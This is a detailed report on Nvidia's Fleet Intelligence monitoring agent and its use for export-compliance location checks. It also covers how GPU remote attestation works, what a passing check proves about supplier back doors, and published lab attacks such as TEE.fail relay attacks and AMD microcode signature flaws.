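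According to Nvidia's *Releases*, version 1.3.0 of the agent added support for two generations of GPU and new code for communicating with Nvidia's service. It also fixed a flaw that could have let someone inject commands into the agent's database queries, and turned off by default a component that, judging by its name, monitored the programs running on the GPU. Although these look like ordinary improvements, an audit of version 1.2.1 would not have covered the new communication code, and the data leaving the server may also have changed.

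The cloud service's release notes also refer to an "out-of-band collector" and to BMC hostnames. The collector appears to be a second kind of agent that gathers data through the management computer instead of the operating system, so an audit of the host agent would not cover it.

As with signed firmware, a later version of the host agent could add a hidden function, such as lowering a GPU's power cap when Nvidia's service returns a certain reply. An enrolled agent already has a path through the firewall and probably enough privilege to do this.

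The operator can guard against this by reading the changes before installing them, or by staying on an audited version. This gives the operator more protection than with GPU firmware, which the operator cannot rebuild, but the protection would be much weaker if Nvidia required the latest version. The service already notifies customers when an agent is out of date, though Nvidia does not say in its documents that the service rejects old agents.

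### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that it said could not modify GPU configurations. Nvidia also repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. The general release in May 2026 was free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. It was still voluntary, and customers had to apply, according to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*.

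The pressure to join grew in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-compliance programmes and would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that more than 100,000 GPUs are already covered, according to Nvidia, and that the records are used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

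*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said the requirement would help combat smuggling and that it would keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment. A tool for helping operators look after their machines had become a tool for checking on the operators, a change that needed no new code in the agent.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, did not list the GPU generations covered, and did not say what happens to an operator that declines. Voltgrid News describes the tool as now "a condition of buying", which would mean that an operator that refuses it cannot buy future chips. This is a reasonable guess, but Nvidia has not confirmed it. Operators may adopt the tool even without an explicit threat. Richard Rudometkin,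 a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

It is also unclear who will see the data. In the documented system, a customer's administrator decides which other organisations get access. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes one role for the customer's cloud provider and another, with slightly less hardware detail, for any other organisation. Nvidia also collects what it calls anonymous fault signals from all customers to help predict failures.

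The documents suggest a fairly modest arrangement for BIS. Customers can request an inventory report as a PDF digitally signed by Nvidia, which an operator could give to an auditor. But Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data outside audits. The customer's sharing settings offer little protection, because Nvidia holds the data on its own service and a US authority could order the company to hand the data over.

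### What Nvidia can know about a GPU's location

Nvidia's manuals contain surprisingly little about location, given what the company now wants the service to do. Each machine can be assigned to a "compute zone", which groups machines at the same site. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the operator supplies this label when enrolling the machine, so a dishonest operator could presumably label a server in Shenzhen "Singapore". The service's programming interface also has location fields for machines and zones, but the release notes do not explain where the values come from.

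Press reports make stronger claims about location tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* said the original opt-in software could detect a GPU's physical location, and TechSpot wrote that it could "pinpoint" each GPU. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server telemetry and communication delays to locate GPUs. This is plausible, but Nvidia's installation and configuration guides don't describe any such measurement.

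Location by signal delay, the kind of check that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund has in mind, relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. If *t* is the round-trip time between a trusted server and the chip, and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* between them must satisfy

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km away. A suspicious verifier might use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 km per second, in case part of the route is a radio link, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

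The chip is usually closer than the limit, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay. An operator can add more delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make a distant chip answer sooner. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China. A 30-millisecond reply does not, because it gives a limit of 3,000 km, which includes Guangzhou. Timing the chip from several servers narrows its location to the area within every server's limit.

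Published accuracy estimates are finer than these examples. The Action Fund's figure was about 50 miles. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports an estimate of about 20 miles at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. By the formula, a limit of 20 miles (32 km) needs a round trip of at most about 0.32 milliseconds in fibre, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km. Accuracy of 20 miles therefore requires a nearby server and very little delay along the route. Even then, the method could not reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it would not reveal who was renting the chip.

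The verifier must also confirm that the reply came from the right chip. Without a signature, a computer near the server could reply in place of a GPU thousands of kilometres away. To prevent this, the server usually sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a key that never leaves the chip. Fleet Intelligence collects signed evidence only from Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so any location check through the agent would be easier to fake on Hopper. According to Voltgrid News, Tech Times also warned that a well-resourced adversary could fake a permitted location.

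Because the agent's code is open, an operator can read and rebuild it and so be fairly confident about what it sends. The operator can also change it to send false readings, which makes policing harder. Signed measurements protect against some of this tampering, but they do not protect a temperature reading or a compute-zone label.

### Fleet Intelligence under the five-question test

The requirement changes the answers to the working test for back doors, even if the software stays the same:

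| | Opt-in service, from December 2025 | Requirement for non-US neoclouds |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed? | Yes; source public by March 2026 | The tool, yes; the location method and BIS's access, only in part |
| Authorised? | Yes, by installing and enrolling | Yes, but under commercial pressure |
| Refusable? | Yes, by uninstalling | Technically yes; Nvidia has not stated the price |
| Limited? | Yes, to readings, in the published version | Same readings, so far as Nvidia has disclosed; wider use |
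| Recorded? | Outgoing data, yes | Outgoing data, yes; who reads them afterwards, unclear |

The original service passes comfortably. The mandatory one probably passes too, since the operator can still remove the agent with one command, and nothing in Nvidia's documents suggests that the GPU would then slow down or stop. If the only penalty is that Nvidia stops selling the operator chips, the requirement is a condition of trade, though a harsh one for a company whose business is renting out GPUs. The requirement would be much closer to a kill switch if Nvidia withheld software licences or security fixes from GPUs the operator had already bought.

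The neocloud's customers have less say. Nvidia offers the service to cloud tenants as well as owners, but a tenant who rents a whole server cannot refuse an agent that the provider must run. The tenant also may not know that Nvidia can see how heavily the GPUs are used.

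## How remote attestation works and what a pass proves

An operator can read the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, but not the GPU's firmware. Remote attestation at least identifies that firmware, because the GPU sends signed fingerprints of it for checking. Fleet Intelligence's integrity check relies on remote attestation, and so does confidential computing, where a customer's software normally waits for a pass before giving the GPU any secrets.

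A pass is good evidence that no outsider or operator has replaced the firmware, but it provides almost no evidence about the supplier, because the supplier decides what counts as a pass.

### The five roles

The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, so nobody has to follow it. The vocabulary fits Nvidia's system well, and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe how Nvidia's GPUs attest to a customer.

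| Role | Job | Who does it for an Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce honest evidence | Nvidia, through its certificates |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved firmware should give | Nvidia, through its Reference Integrity Manifests |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and returns a result | Nvidia's cloud service, or software that the customer runs |
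| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The customer or the operator |

Suppose a hospital wants to process patient records on a rented GPU. The hospital is the relying party. It asks for evidence from the GPU, has a verifier check the evidence, and sends the records only if the result is good enough.

Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation can show a system to be in a good state, "for some value of 'good'". The reference-value provider largely decides what counts as good. Their document also allows one organisation to hold several roles, and Nvidia holds at least two of the five.

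### Hashes, signatures and nonces

The fingerprints are hashes, as in firmware signing. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as the first, so a matching hash identifies firmware very reliably. But a matching hash, like a valid signature, does not show what the firmware does.

In attestation, the chip signs its measurements and an outside verifier checks the signature, whereas in secure boot Nvidia signs the firmware and the chip checks the signature. The measurements can travel through a driver, an operating system and a network that the verifier does not trust, because none of these can alter a measurement without invalidating the signature.

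An attacker could record an accurate report, replace the firmware and then send the old report again, with its signature still valid. To prevent this, the verifier begins each check by sending a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before. The GPU includes the nonce in the report before signing it. An old report contains an old nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows only that the device signed the report after the verifier chose that number. The device could have taken the measurements much earlier, for instance when it started up, and stored them.

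### How Nvidia attests a GPU

The process begins in the factory, where Nvidia gives each GPU its own private key, the Device Identity Key. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that the company fuses this key into the chip and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host system. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

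Every later step in attestation depends on how carefully the factory handles the device's key. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to provide one. The manufacturer can generate the key outside the device and copy it in, which requires both the generator and the path to the chip to be secure. Or the device can generate its own key, and the secret part never leaves it. Nvidia describes a key fused at manufacture, which fits either method.

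When the GPU starts, its unchangeable boot code loads and authenticates the first piece of replaceable firmware for the GSP, the GPU's control processor. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU then mixes a secret fused into the chip with measurements of specific firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key:

attestation key = *f*(fused secret, firmware measurements)

Nobody can compute the function *f* without the secret. If someone changes the firmware used in the calculation, the GPU derives a different attestation key, so the altered firmware never gets the approved version's key. The GPU signs the new public key with its identity key to create an attestation certificate.

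The verifier now sends its nonce and collects five certificates. Each one confirms a public key, and the key above it in the chain provides the signature:

| Certificate | Source | Signed with |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The identity key in the chip |
| Device identity | The GPU | Nvidia's provisioner key |
| Provisioner | The driver | Nvidia's key for the GPU model |
| Model | The driver | Nvidia's root key |
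| Root | The verifier's own copy | Itself |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own copy. Otherwise a hostile driver could supply a complete, consistent certificate chain leading to a root the attacker had made up.

The verifier also checks with Nvidia's revocation service that each certificate is still valid. Nvidia can revoke a certificate, for example if its private key leaks. If the signatures and certificates pass these checks, the verifier examines the report itself.

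The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Another block identifies the versions of the GPU's driver and VBIOS, which is firmware in the card's flash memory. The verifier checks the report's signature with the key in the attestation certificate. It then uses the versions to fetch two Reference Integrity Manifests from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Nvidia signs these manifests as well, and the verifier checks their certificates in the same way.

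The last step is the comparison. If *m*ᵢ is the measurement in record *i*, and *G*ᵢ is the set of values that the manifests allow for that record, the verifier requires

*m*ᵢ ∈ *G*ᵢ for every record *i* that the manifests cover.

One mismatch is enough for a fail. If every check succeeds, the customer can switch the GPU into its ready state and begin work.

The manifests may cover fewer than 64 records. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the individual checks behind a result, includes a check that the driver and VBIOS manifests do not both have an "active" measurement for the same record. This implies that a manifest can leave some records inactive. Other checks cover the nonce, the status of every certificate, and whether the firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate matches the report. The result also shows whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging facilities are enabled.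 A careful customer would check the debugging status even after a pass, since debugging facilities can give an outsider a way into a chip.

A GPU can fail attestation without having been tampered with. The same list of checks includes whether a certificate has expired and whether the verifier managed to fetch the manifests, so an ordinary network fault can prevent a pass.

### What Nvidia does not measure

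The word "driver" in "driver manifest" is misleading, because Nvidia's attestation does not directly check the part of the driver that runs on the server's main processor. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user is surprised that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of the driver. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip.

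This division is sensible because the GPU can't reliably inspect software on another processor. Confidential computing therefore adds a second attestation. AMD's and Intel's server processors can sign a report on the virtual machine they have started, and the customer checks that report along with the GPU's. A customer who checks only the GPU's report could be running a driver that someone has modified.

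The GPU's report also leaves out the BMC and the network card, so a back door in the BMC's firmware would not affect the report. The IETF's wiki shows that Nvidia publishes reference values for network cards and for the switches that connect GPUs, so an operator can check some of these parts individually.

It is unclear which part of the chip does the measuring. Gu and colleagues found that it is the FSP, the processor that starts first, according to an Nvidia talk, but SEC2, the processor that handles keys, according to Nvidia's patents. They think the difference is unimportant for security, because customers have to trust both processors anyway. That is right for a customer who worries about the operator, but someone looking for a back door would want to know which processor it is, because attestation depends on the measuring code reporting accurately.

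### Blackwell, Vera Rubin and other suppliers

The basic protocol seems to have survived from Hopper into later generations, but Nvidia has changed the system around it. Gu and colleagues concluded from the driver's source code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, whereas the FSP does this on Hopper. An auditor who had worked out Hopper's start-up sequence would have to redo part of that work for Blackwell.

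The larger changes from Hopper to Blackwell are in the links between chips. A Hopper GPU in confidential mode encrypts data before exchanging it with the main processor through shared memory. Blackwell can also use direct encrypted connections if the processor supports them, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Hopper has a mode in which attestation covers a group of eight GPUs and four switches, but Nvidia left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell has encryption hardware in the links between GPUs, and its confidential mode covers up to eight GPUs.

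Vera Rubin extends the protected system to a full rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to Nvidia. A verifier must then establish that all the parts are genuine and that they belong together. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, listed this among the unsolved problems in the summary of a conference talk, and named relay and substitution attacks as the danger. In a relay attack, a compromised GPU receives the verifier's nonce, passes it to a healthy GPU elsewhere and returns the healthy one's signed answer. The nonce does not prevent this because the answer is new, even though it comes from the wrong chip. The verifier needs a way to tie each answer to a particular place in the rack.

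Nertney and Gilson also describe how attestation began in confidential computing and is spreading to fleet monitoring and "out-of-band" checks. The out-of-band checks presumably go through the management computer, which would let an operator check a GPU without trusting the server's operating system to deliver the request.

The confidential modes of AMD's and Intel's processors also rely on a report signed by the processor, with measurements taken at start-up and certificates from the vendor, as Schambach and colleagues explain. For accelerators, the draft management specification by engineers at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google includes attestation among its common functions. If other GPU makers adopt it, customers could request evidence from each in the same way. They would still depend on each maker's own certificates and reference values, so switching supplier would mean trusting a different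 maker.

### The exact inference

A pass supports a fairly narrow conclusion, and only under three conditions:

1. The supplier's certificates are honest, meaning that Nvidia has certified only keys that are inside genuine chips.
2. Nobody has extracted or copied the keys.
3. The measuring code works, so that the report describes the firmware the GPU really loaded.

If all three hold and the verifier works correctly, a pass shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU started with firmware matching the reference values.

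Each condition is necessary. If Nvidia certified a key held in an ordinary computer, that computer could imitate a GPU perfectly. Anyone with a leaked attestation key could sign any 64 measurements they liked. If a flaw in the measuring code let an attacker load one file and measure another, the report would have a valid signature but the wrong contents. Researchers have found flaws in the implementation and have forged passing results in the laboratory.

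The customer cannot check the first condition, and outsiders can only partly test the third. In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, the bottom layer of a device is a root of trust because no evidence about it exists. Each start-up stage measures the next, so nothing measures the first. The verifier accepts that layer because the manufacturer vouches for it.

"Genuine" in the conclusion means that Nvidia made the chip and gave it a key, not that anyone has inspected the circuits. "Matching" means that the firmware is a version Nvidia has listed, though the owner might not accept that version after reading its code.

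### Three cases

Suppose an attacker has stolen a BMC password and wants the GPU to run an altered copy of the GSP's firmware. Secure boot should reject the file because the attacker cannot sign it. If the attacker knows a flaw that gets the file past secure boot, attestation provides a second defence, because the altered file's hash does not match the manifest and the check fails.

To pass attestation by having the altered firmware report the approved hashes, the attacker would also need to compromise the code that takes the measurements. That code runs earlier and measures the new file before letting it run. The measurements may also change the attestation key, and the firmware identifier in the certificate has to match the report. The same defence works against a dishonest operator, who already has the BMC password.

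A downgrade, in which an attacker installs old firmware that Nvidia signed but that has a known flaw, is harder to catch. The verifier chooses its manifests according to the version that the GPU reports, so it could compare the old firmware with the old reference values and return a pass. Nvidia can prevent this by revoking the certificate behind the old manifest. A customer can also prevent it by setting a minimum version, because the result includes the version numbers.

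Suppose the supplier is the adversary, and Nvidia issues the update from the earlier example with a hidden shut-down command. Nvidia signs the firmware and publishes the matching hashes in a signed manifest. The GPU measures the update correctly and signs an accurate report, and the verifier returns a pass because every record matches. Attestation has worked correctly, since the GPU is running the firmware Nvidia intended, including the shut-down command.

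An insider at Nvidia might or might not get the same result. Nvidia says it generates manifests as part of building the VBIOS, so an insider who slipped code into the source before a build would automatically get matching reference values. An insider who could misuse the signing system but had no influence over the manifests would produce firmware that passed secure boot and failed attestation. This is an advantage of attestation over signatures alone, since someone who misuses the signing system must also corrupt the manifests, and the company could keep the two separate.

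In the third case, the hidden function is in the circuits. For example, a small group of transistors could monitor data moving through the chip and stop the clock when a particular 128-bit pattern appears. The firmware is the approved version, so its hashes match, and the circuit has no file to hash. Fuse measurements would not reveal the circuit either, because they record settings, not the layout of the logic. The GPU passes attestation before the pattern arrives and, depending on what the circuit does, might also pass afterwards.

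One way to compare these cases is to ask how much a pass should change an owner's mind. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio

P(pass | hidden change) / P(pass | no hidden change).

If an outsider has replaced the firmware, the probability of a pass is close to zero as long as the three conditions hold, so a pass is strong evidence that nobody has done this. If the supplier has approved a function or built it into the silicon, a pass is nearly as likely as it would be without the function. The ratio is therefore about 1, and an owner who thought there was a 5% chance of such a function before the check should still think so afterwards, even if the GPU passes every day for a year.

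The dispute over the H20 was almost entirely about the supplier. Nvidia's release notes list the H20 among the Hopper GPUs that support confidential mode, so Chinese inspectors with suitable servers could probably have attested one. A pass would have shown that the chip was running firmware approved by Nvidia. The CAC had not suggested otherwise, but it was worried about what Nvidia might have approved.

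### What a customer-run verifier changes

Nvidia (2026) describes three attestation services in its licence terms for confidential computing. The first publishes reference values for known-good Nvidia firmware. The second reports whether Nvidia's certificates are valid or revoked. The third compares evidence from a device with the reference values and returns a signed pass or fail. A customer who uses all three relies on Nvidia to check whether its own chip is running firmware it has approved.

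Nvidia recommends this arrangement in the title of a page, *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, where NRAS is the cloud verifier. The label makes sense if the threat is an attacker in the customer's own network, who might tamper with a verifier or a list of reference values stored there. Nvidia also runs its verifier inside a protected environment that is itself attested. But "most secure" is the wrong description for a customer who is worried about Nvidia.

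The alternative is to check the evidence locally. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a model in which the customer's software compares the evidence with reference values, but still gets those values and the revocation data from Nvidia's cloud. Intel's attestation service offers a similar option with the same dependence. For sites without an internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a program that keeps copies of the reference values and revocation data on the premises. Access to it requires an agreement with Nvidia.

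If the customer runs the verifier, Nvidia cannot return a false pass for a particular machine without supplying a false manifest, which the customer can keep as evidence. Customers could compare copies of their manifests to find out whether Nvidia had given them different reference values. Public logs are based on the same idea. The customer can also apply stricter rules than Nvidia does, such as accepting only one firmware version that its own staff have tested.

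Working from stored copies may also improve privacy, because the verifier has less need to send identifying data to Nvidia. Under the licence terms, Nvidia may collect the customer's IP address and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU.

A local verifier doesn't change the result in the second and third cases, because the supplier's altered firmware still matches the supplier's manifest and the hidden circuit still has no measurement. Nvidia is no longer the verifier, but it remains the endorser and reference-value provider.

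A determined owner could reduce the dependence further. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can store the keys of individual devices instead of trusting everything a manufacturer endorses, or that an owner can run an endorser for its own devices. A large operator could record the keys and measurements of its GPUs when they arrive and treat any later change as suspicious until it was explained. This would expose an unannounced update, even one that Nvidia had signed, but not anything already in the GPU when it arrived.

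Nvidia could also make a healthy GPU fail attestation by revoking its certificate. If a company's systems release their decryption keys only after a pass, they would refuse to use that GPU the next time it started. As with the vGPU licence check, work would stop because Nvidia withheld something, but the GPU itself would keep running, and whoever wrote the rule requiring a pass could change it. Customers therefore have good reason to control that rule as well as the verifier.

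Tenants have reason to worry about the operator as well as Nvidia. An operator that keeps local copies of Nvidia's data might serve old copies and hide a revocation. Nvidia's terms forbid this. They require companies that store the data to say how often they refresh it, to pass on revocations promptly, and to let their customers go directly to Nvidia. A tenant who distrusts the operator should probably do so, though there is no better source for a tenant who distrusts Nvidia itself.

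### From start-up to running state

Attestation mostly describes how a GPU started. Nvidia calls it "typically a one-time startup event" for confidential workloads. Fleet Intelligence repeats the check daily, which helps catch a machine that has restarted with different firmware. But a new signature may cover an old measurement, as the discussion of nonces showed.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that hardware prevents anyone from modifying the GPU's firmware after it has loaded, until the next reset. If that protection works, the measurements taken at start-up remain an accurate record of the code until then.

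But approved code can still behave in ways its developers never intended. Programs keep temporary data in an area of memory called the stack, along with the address to return to when a function finishes. If a program writes too much data into a space there, it can overwrite that address. An attacker who controls the data can then make the program run any code already in memory. This attack changes no files, so every hash remains correct.

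Earlier researchers had shown that this works on programs running on Nvidia GPUs. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), a group mainly from Nvidia, built a system called *WarpGuard* to detect it. WarpGuard first analyses each GPU program and maps its permitted paths, listing which block of code can follow which. While the program runs, added instructions record the blocks it enters. A verifier checks this record against the map and raises an alarm if the program makes a jump that the map does not contain.

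A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one separately would produce far too much data. Nvidia's GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally carry out the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore records one entry for each warp. If the threads in a warp take different paths, it records each path.

The system also checks what happens when the main processor hands a program to the GPU. An attacker could leave every program intact but send the wrong one, for example by swapping a robot's obstacle detector for another approved model that usually reports a clear path. WarpGuard records a hash of the program, its settings and the place in the main software that launched it, so a verifier can check whether the three belong together.

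To test WarpGuard, the researchers repeated a known attack. A GPU program called a function that added 1 to a value, and an oversized input overwrote the function's return address so that the program jumped to another function that added 10. Both functions were part of the original file, so a hash check at loading time would have passed. WarpGuard's simplest test, which checks that each recorded block exists somewhere on the map, also passed. WarpGuard detected the attack because the map did not allow a jump between the two functions.

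Recording every block of code slowed eight AI models by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Recording only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. Even the lowest figure nearly halves the GPUs' output, which a data-centre operator would be unlikely to accept. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording instructions, and the researchers suggest that tracing hardware in future GPUs could reduce it.

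Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard only on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board for robots and similar devices, though they expect the method to work on servers. The prototype leaves some checks to a person or to other software. It also keeps its records briefly in GPU memory before sending them, and an attacker who had taken over a GPU program might be able to alter them there. The method also has difficulty with AI software that generates GPU programs while it runs, as PyTorch sometimes does, because nobody can map those programs in advance.

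WarpGuard monitors the customer's programs, not the GPU's own firmware. It treats the operating system, the driver and Nvidia's CUDA software as trustworthy, so it would not detect a hidden command handled by the GSP. Extending the method to firmware would help against an attacker who hijacks the GSP through a flaw. It would help much less against the supplier, because WarpGuard builds its map of permitted paths from the program itself. If Nvidia had deliberately included a shut-down routine, the map would show it as permitted, and the verifier would raise no alarm when the GPU ran it.

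## Laboratory studies of Nvidia's attestation

Outside researchers have tested parts of Nvidia's attestation that customers must take on trust. A group at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied the H100's confidential mode about as closely as outsiders can. Another group, mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked the server's main processor instead of the GPU, which was enough to make the GPU's successful attestation meaningless.

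### Reconstructing a closed system

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State used a server with eight H100s and AMD processors. Its confidential mode could use only one GPU at a time, so they assigned one to a confidential virtual machine. The main processor encrypts this virtual machine's memory to keep the operator from reading it.

Nvidia publishes the source code for the part of its driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, so the researchers added code to log the messages the driver sent to the GPU. CUDA is closed-source, so they replaced the encryption library it relies on with a modified copy to record which keys CUDA used. They took the names of 1,588 commands from Nvidia's developer kit and matched them to the traffic.

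The researchers got a fairly detailed picture of the messages between the driver and the GPU, but learned much less about what happens inside the chip. The firmware on its control processors and most of CUDA stayed closed. SEC2, the processor that handles keys, can decrypt data but not encrypt it, and the researchers could not tell why. Recent drivers also create an unused key for the memory-erasing channel. The researchers guess that Nvidia is keeping the key for a future improvement. That is plausible, and anyone looking for a back door would have to rule out many harmless oddities like this one.

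The group then examined six paths between the main processor and the GPU. Data on these paths passes through memory or connections that the operator can read, so it needs encryption and signatures.

| Path | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encryption hides the contents, but the operator can read and change information about the queue |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encryption hides the contents, but timing gives a hint of the size |
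| Reports of memory faults | The operator can see that a fault has occurred; low risk |
| Memory shared by processor and GPU | Encryption covers most of it, but not some of SEC2's queue data |
| Erasing memory after use | The operator can read the commands and alter the signal that the job is finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Most of what leaks is housekeeping information, but an operator could use it to work out roughly what a customer's GPU is doing. For some commands, the exposed queue data identify the type of command with high accuracy. The researchers also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. Changing the queue might also let an operator repeat, reorder or drop commands, but Gu and colleagues describe this only as a possibility. The last row is the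 largest gap, because models and users' data travel by that path.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's product-security team and recommended encrypting the remaining information. Nvidia does not seem to have replied publicly.

### What the study can show about hidden functions

The study treats the operator as the adversary and everything inside the GPU as trustworthy, as is normal in this field, so it did not search for back doors. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models, also assumes that the H100 measures and reports its own configuration accurately.

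The register scan comes closest to a search for hidden functions. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned values and remain unexplained.

A zero could mean that nothing exists at that address or that Nvidia's firewall is hiding a working register, and the researchers could not tell which. The firewall that protects a customer from the operator therefore also hinders an inspector. The program only read the registers, and a register that returns zero when read might still accept a command, so a scan like this can't establish how many commands a chip accepts.

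The traffic logs have a similar limit, because they contain only the commands that the driver sent during the tests. If the GSP's firmware contained a shut-down command that the driver never sent, it would not appear in them.

The same methods could detect a cruder back door, such as one that regularly passed unexpected messages through the driver or gave the operator access to customers' memory in confidential mode. The results show no sign of either, but the researchers were not looking for them, and they tested one version of the card's firmware and two of the driver.

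The 1,042 fields mainly raise questions about the operator, because reaching them by this route requires control of the host. A supplier would first have to get into the server. Nvidia could answer many of these questions by publishing what each field does, and an operator could then at least compare the list with the chip.

### TEE.fail

A confidential virtual machine is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area in which the processor isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. *TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, describes an attack that breaks the TEEs on current server processors from both Intel and AMD. The attacker must open the server and attach equipment to its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of this equipment at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and say that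 a hobbyist could do the same.

The researchers extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. This let them sign false reports for software that had no protection. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other for chatting with a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran unprotected.

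Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running on one of AMD's newest server chips, even though these chips have an extra feature meant to stop earlier attacks of this type. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

### Why a weakness in the CPU reaches the GPU

Chuang and colleagues gave Nvidia's verifier a valid report from a genuine GPU with approved firmware, but the GPU was in another computer. They did not need to steal a GPU's key or change its firmware, because a pass is not supposed to show which computer the GPU is in.

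The hospital in the earlier example needs to know more than that. Before it sends patient records, it needs all of the following to be true:

- a genuine main processor is protecting a virtual machine that runs the expected software
- a genuine GPU has started with approved firmware
- that virtual machine is using that GPU

The main processor's report covers the first point and the GPU's report covers the second. For the third, the hospital relies on the confidential virtual machine, which collects the GPU's report, sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and holds back the records until the checks succeed. The hospital trusts the virtual machine because the main processor has attested to its code.

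An operator who can forge the main processor's report can replace the virtual machine with an ordinary program. That program can obtain a report from a healthy GPU elsewhere, forward it to the hospital and give the operator unrestricted access to the records. This is a relay attack, which a fresh nonce does not prevent.

The researchers told SecurityWeek that confidential virtual machines are "the trust anchor" in Nvidia's system. Gu and colleagues had reached the same view in their work on the GPU, writing that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

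Newer servers add another component that the customer can't fully check. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of confidential computing on Blackwell, describes how an operator can divide the GPUs in a B300 server among several tenants in groups of one, two, four or eight, while the tenants share the switches that connect the GPUs. A tenant can verify the main processor's evidence, the GPU's mode and the general health of the connections. But attestation does not yet cover the program that manages the switches, its settings or the routes it has set, so the tenant has to trust the operator for those. On Hopper, the whole group of GPUs went to one tenant, so a wrong route was less of a concern.

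### Flaws that need no physical access

Anyone with administrator's rights on the host, including an outsider who has stolen them, can exploit some weaknesses in server processors. Google's security team found a serious one in how AMD's chips check microcode, the low-level code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. The processor is meant to reject any microcode update that AMD has not signed.

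AMD used a weak hash function in the signature scheme for its processors' microcode. This allowed a Google team to write arbitrary microcode that the processors accepted as AMD's, according to Google's advisory, which Solar Designer (2025) copied to a security mailing list under the title *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. The team demonstrated this on four generations of chips, Zen 1 to Zen 4. Its test update made the instruction for generating random numbers return 4 every time, but also marked the result as invalid so that properly written software would ignore it, a precaution that a real attacker would not take.

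Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix in December, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 3 February 2025. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors in April. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a complete repair needs new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer, and an operating-system update is not enough. The processors in Gu and colleagues' H100 server belong to one of the affected generations.

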